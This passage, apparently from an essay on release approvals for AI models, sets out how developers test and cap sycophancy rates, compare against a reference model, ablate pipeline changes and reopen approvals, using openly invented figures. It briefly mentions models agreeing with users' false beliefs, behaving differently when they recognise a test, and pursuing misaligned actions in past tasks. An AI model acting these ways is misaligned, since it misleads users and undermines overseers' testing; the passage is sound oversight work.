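3. The developer has tested together the changes most likely to affect this behavior, and has recorded which of them keep the rate low.
4. The approval lapses under stated conditions.

The first claim is about one particular set of weights, with the system prompt and settings planned for release. The developer tests exactly that model, so it doesn't need to retrain with other random seeds, as it would to estimate what each change contributed. Most of the work is generating and grading answers. Test conversations should include situations where the changes interact, such as when a remembered profile contains the user's mistaken belief. The test can't cover behaviors that nobody measures, and its results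 can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

The second claim limits how much change can accumulate across releases. In the table, the reference model has a rate of 2.0%, and two successive releases each raise it by 0.4 percentage points. The figures in brackets are the largest rises plausible at 95% confidence, given 10,000 independent answers from each model.

| Model | Rate | Rise since previous release | Rise since reference model |
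|---|---|---|---|
| **First release** | 2.4% | 0.4 points (0.74) | 0.4 points (0.74) |
| **Second release** | 2.8% | 0.4 points (0.77) | 0.8 points (1.16) |

The second release would pass a 1-point limit if the developer compared it only with the first, but it fails when compared with the reference model because the total rise could plausibly be 1.16 points. The developer can gather more answers to narrow the uncertainty, or reduce the rate.

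This requires keeping the reference model usable and grading both models' answers in the same way. If the developer replaces a language model used for grading, it must also regrade the reference model's answers. The 4% limit is still necessary because a reference model can itself be bad, as OpenAI found when it restored a version of GPT-4o that was also sycophantic. An old model may also look safe only because it lacks the ability to do some kinds of harm. Replacing the reference model resets the baseline, so a developer who replaced it every year could let the rate rise by a point a year.

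For the third claim, the developer first lists the behaviors that each change could plausibly affect. Here the rating signal, memory and the correction examples all bear on whether the model agrees with users. The developer then removes each of these three from the full release. Memory can be switched off without retraining, so this takes two extra post-training runs. The invented results might be:

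| Model | Agreement with false medical statements |
|---|---|
| **All six changes** | 2.4% |
| **Without the rating signal** | 1.5% |
| **With memory switched off** | 2.2% |
| **Without the correction examples** | 9.0% |

The release passes regardless of how these extra models behave, because the first two claims rest on tests of the release itself. But the extra results suggest that the correction examples are suppressing a tendency that other parts of the pipeline encourage. The developer should therefore record that the approval depends on those examples, to warn anyone who later wants to remove them.

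One run of each model can't establish small differences, and testing every combination of the three changes would take more runs. Removing changes one at a time can also miss two protections that back each other up. The most serious gap is in choosing which changes to test together, since few people would have thought to test fact edits with unlearning. An automated search for side effects, like that of Pope and colleagues, can add candidates for testing.

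The fourth claim protects earlier approvals from going out of date. The developer should reopen them if any of these things happens:

- Someone adds, removes, alters or reorders a part of the pipeline.
- The system prompt, memory, reasoning setting or available tools change.
- Live monitoring finds a rate above the limit.
- A new evaluation measures a behavior that the safety case didn't cover.
- Investigators find that a model used to generate or score the training data was misaligned.
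- Six months pass without a full review.

A developer can reopen an approval without repeating all the work behind it. After a change to the system prompt, the developer can rerun the behavioral tests without training a model. When a new evaluation is added, the developer can run it on the current release and the reference model to learn whether the behavior is recent. Past failures are also useful tests. In July 2026, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had pursued misaligned actions, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. A replay like this is practical to repeat after every change, though it tests only for failures already found.

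These conditions depend on people reporting changes accurately. They also give teams a reason to define a change narrowly, because each reopened approval delays a release. An automatic record of the data, code, settings and prompts behind each model would let a reviewer compare two records instead of relying on a team's summary.

### Changes written by AI

AI systems may increase the number of changes that such a process has to handle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic measured both figures itself and used its own models to rate who led the work. Neither figure counts changes to training pipelines, so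 they don't show that each release now combines more of them. If releases do combine more changes, testing the claims about the final model takes little extra work, because there is still one model per release. Deciding which changes to test together gets harder, since doubling the number of changes from 20 to 40 raises the number of pairs from 190 to 780. Picardi and colleagues expect human experts to make such judgments, and they may not keep up. AI systems could help write the impact reports, but a model that overlooked a side effect when writing a change may overlook it again when reviewing it. A developer who can't review changes fast enough can put fewer of them in each release.
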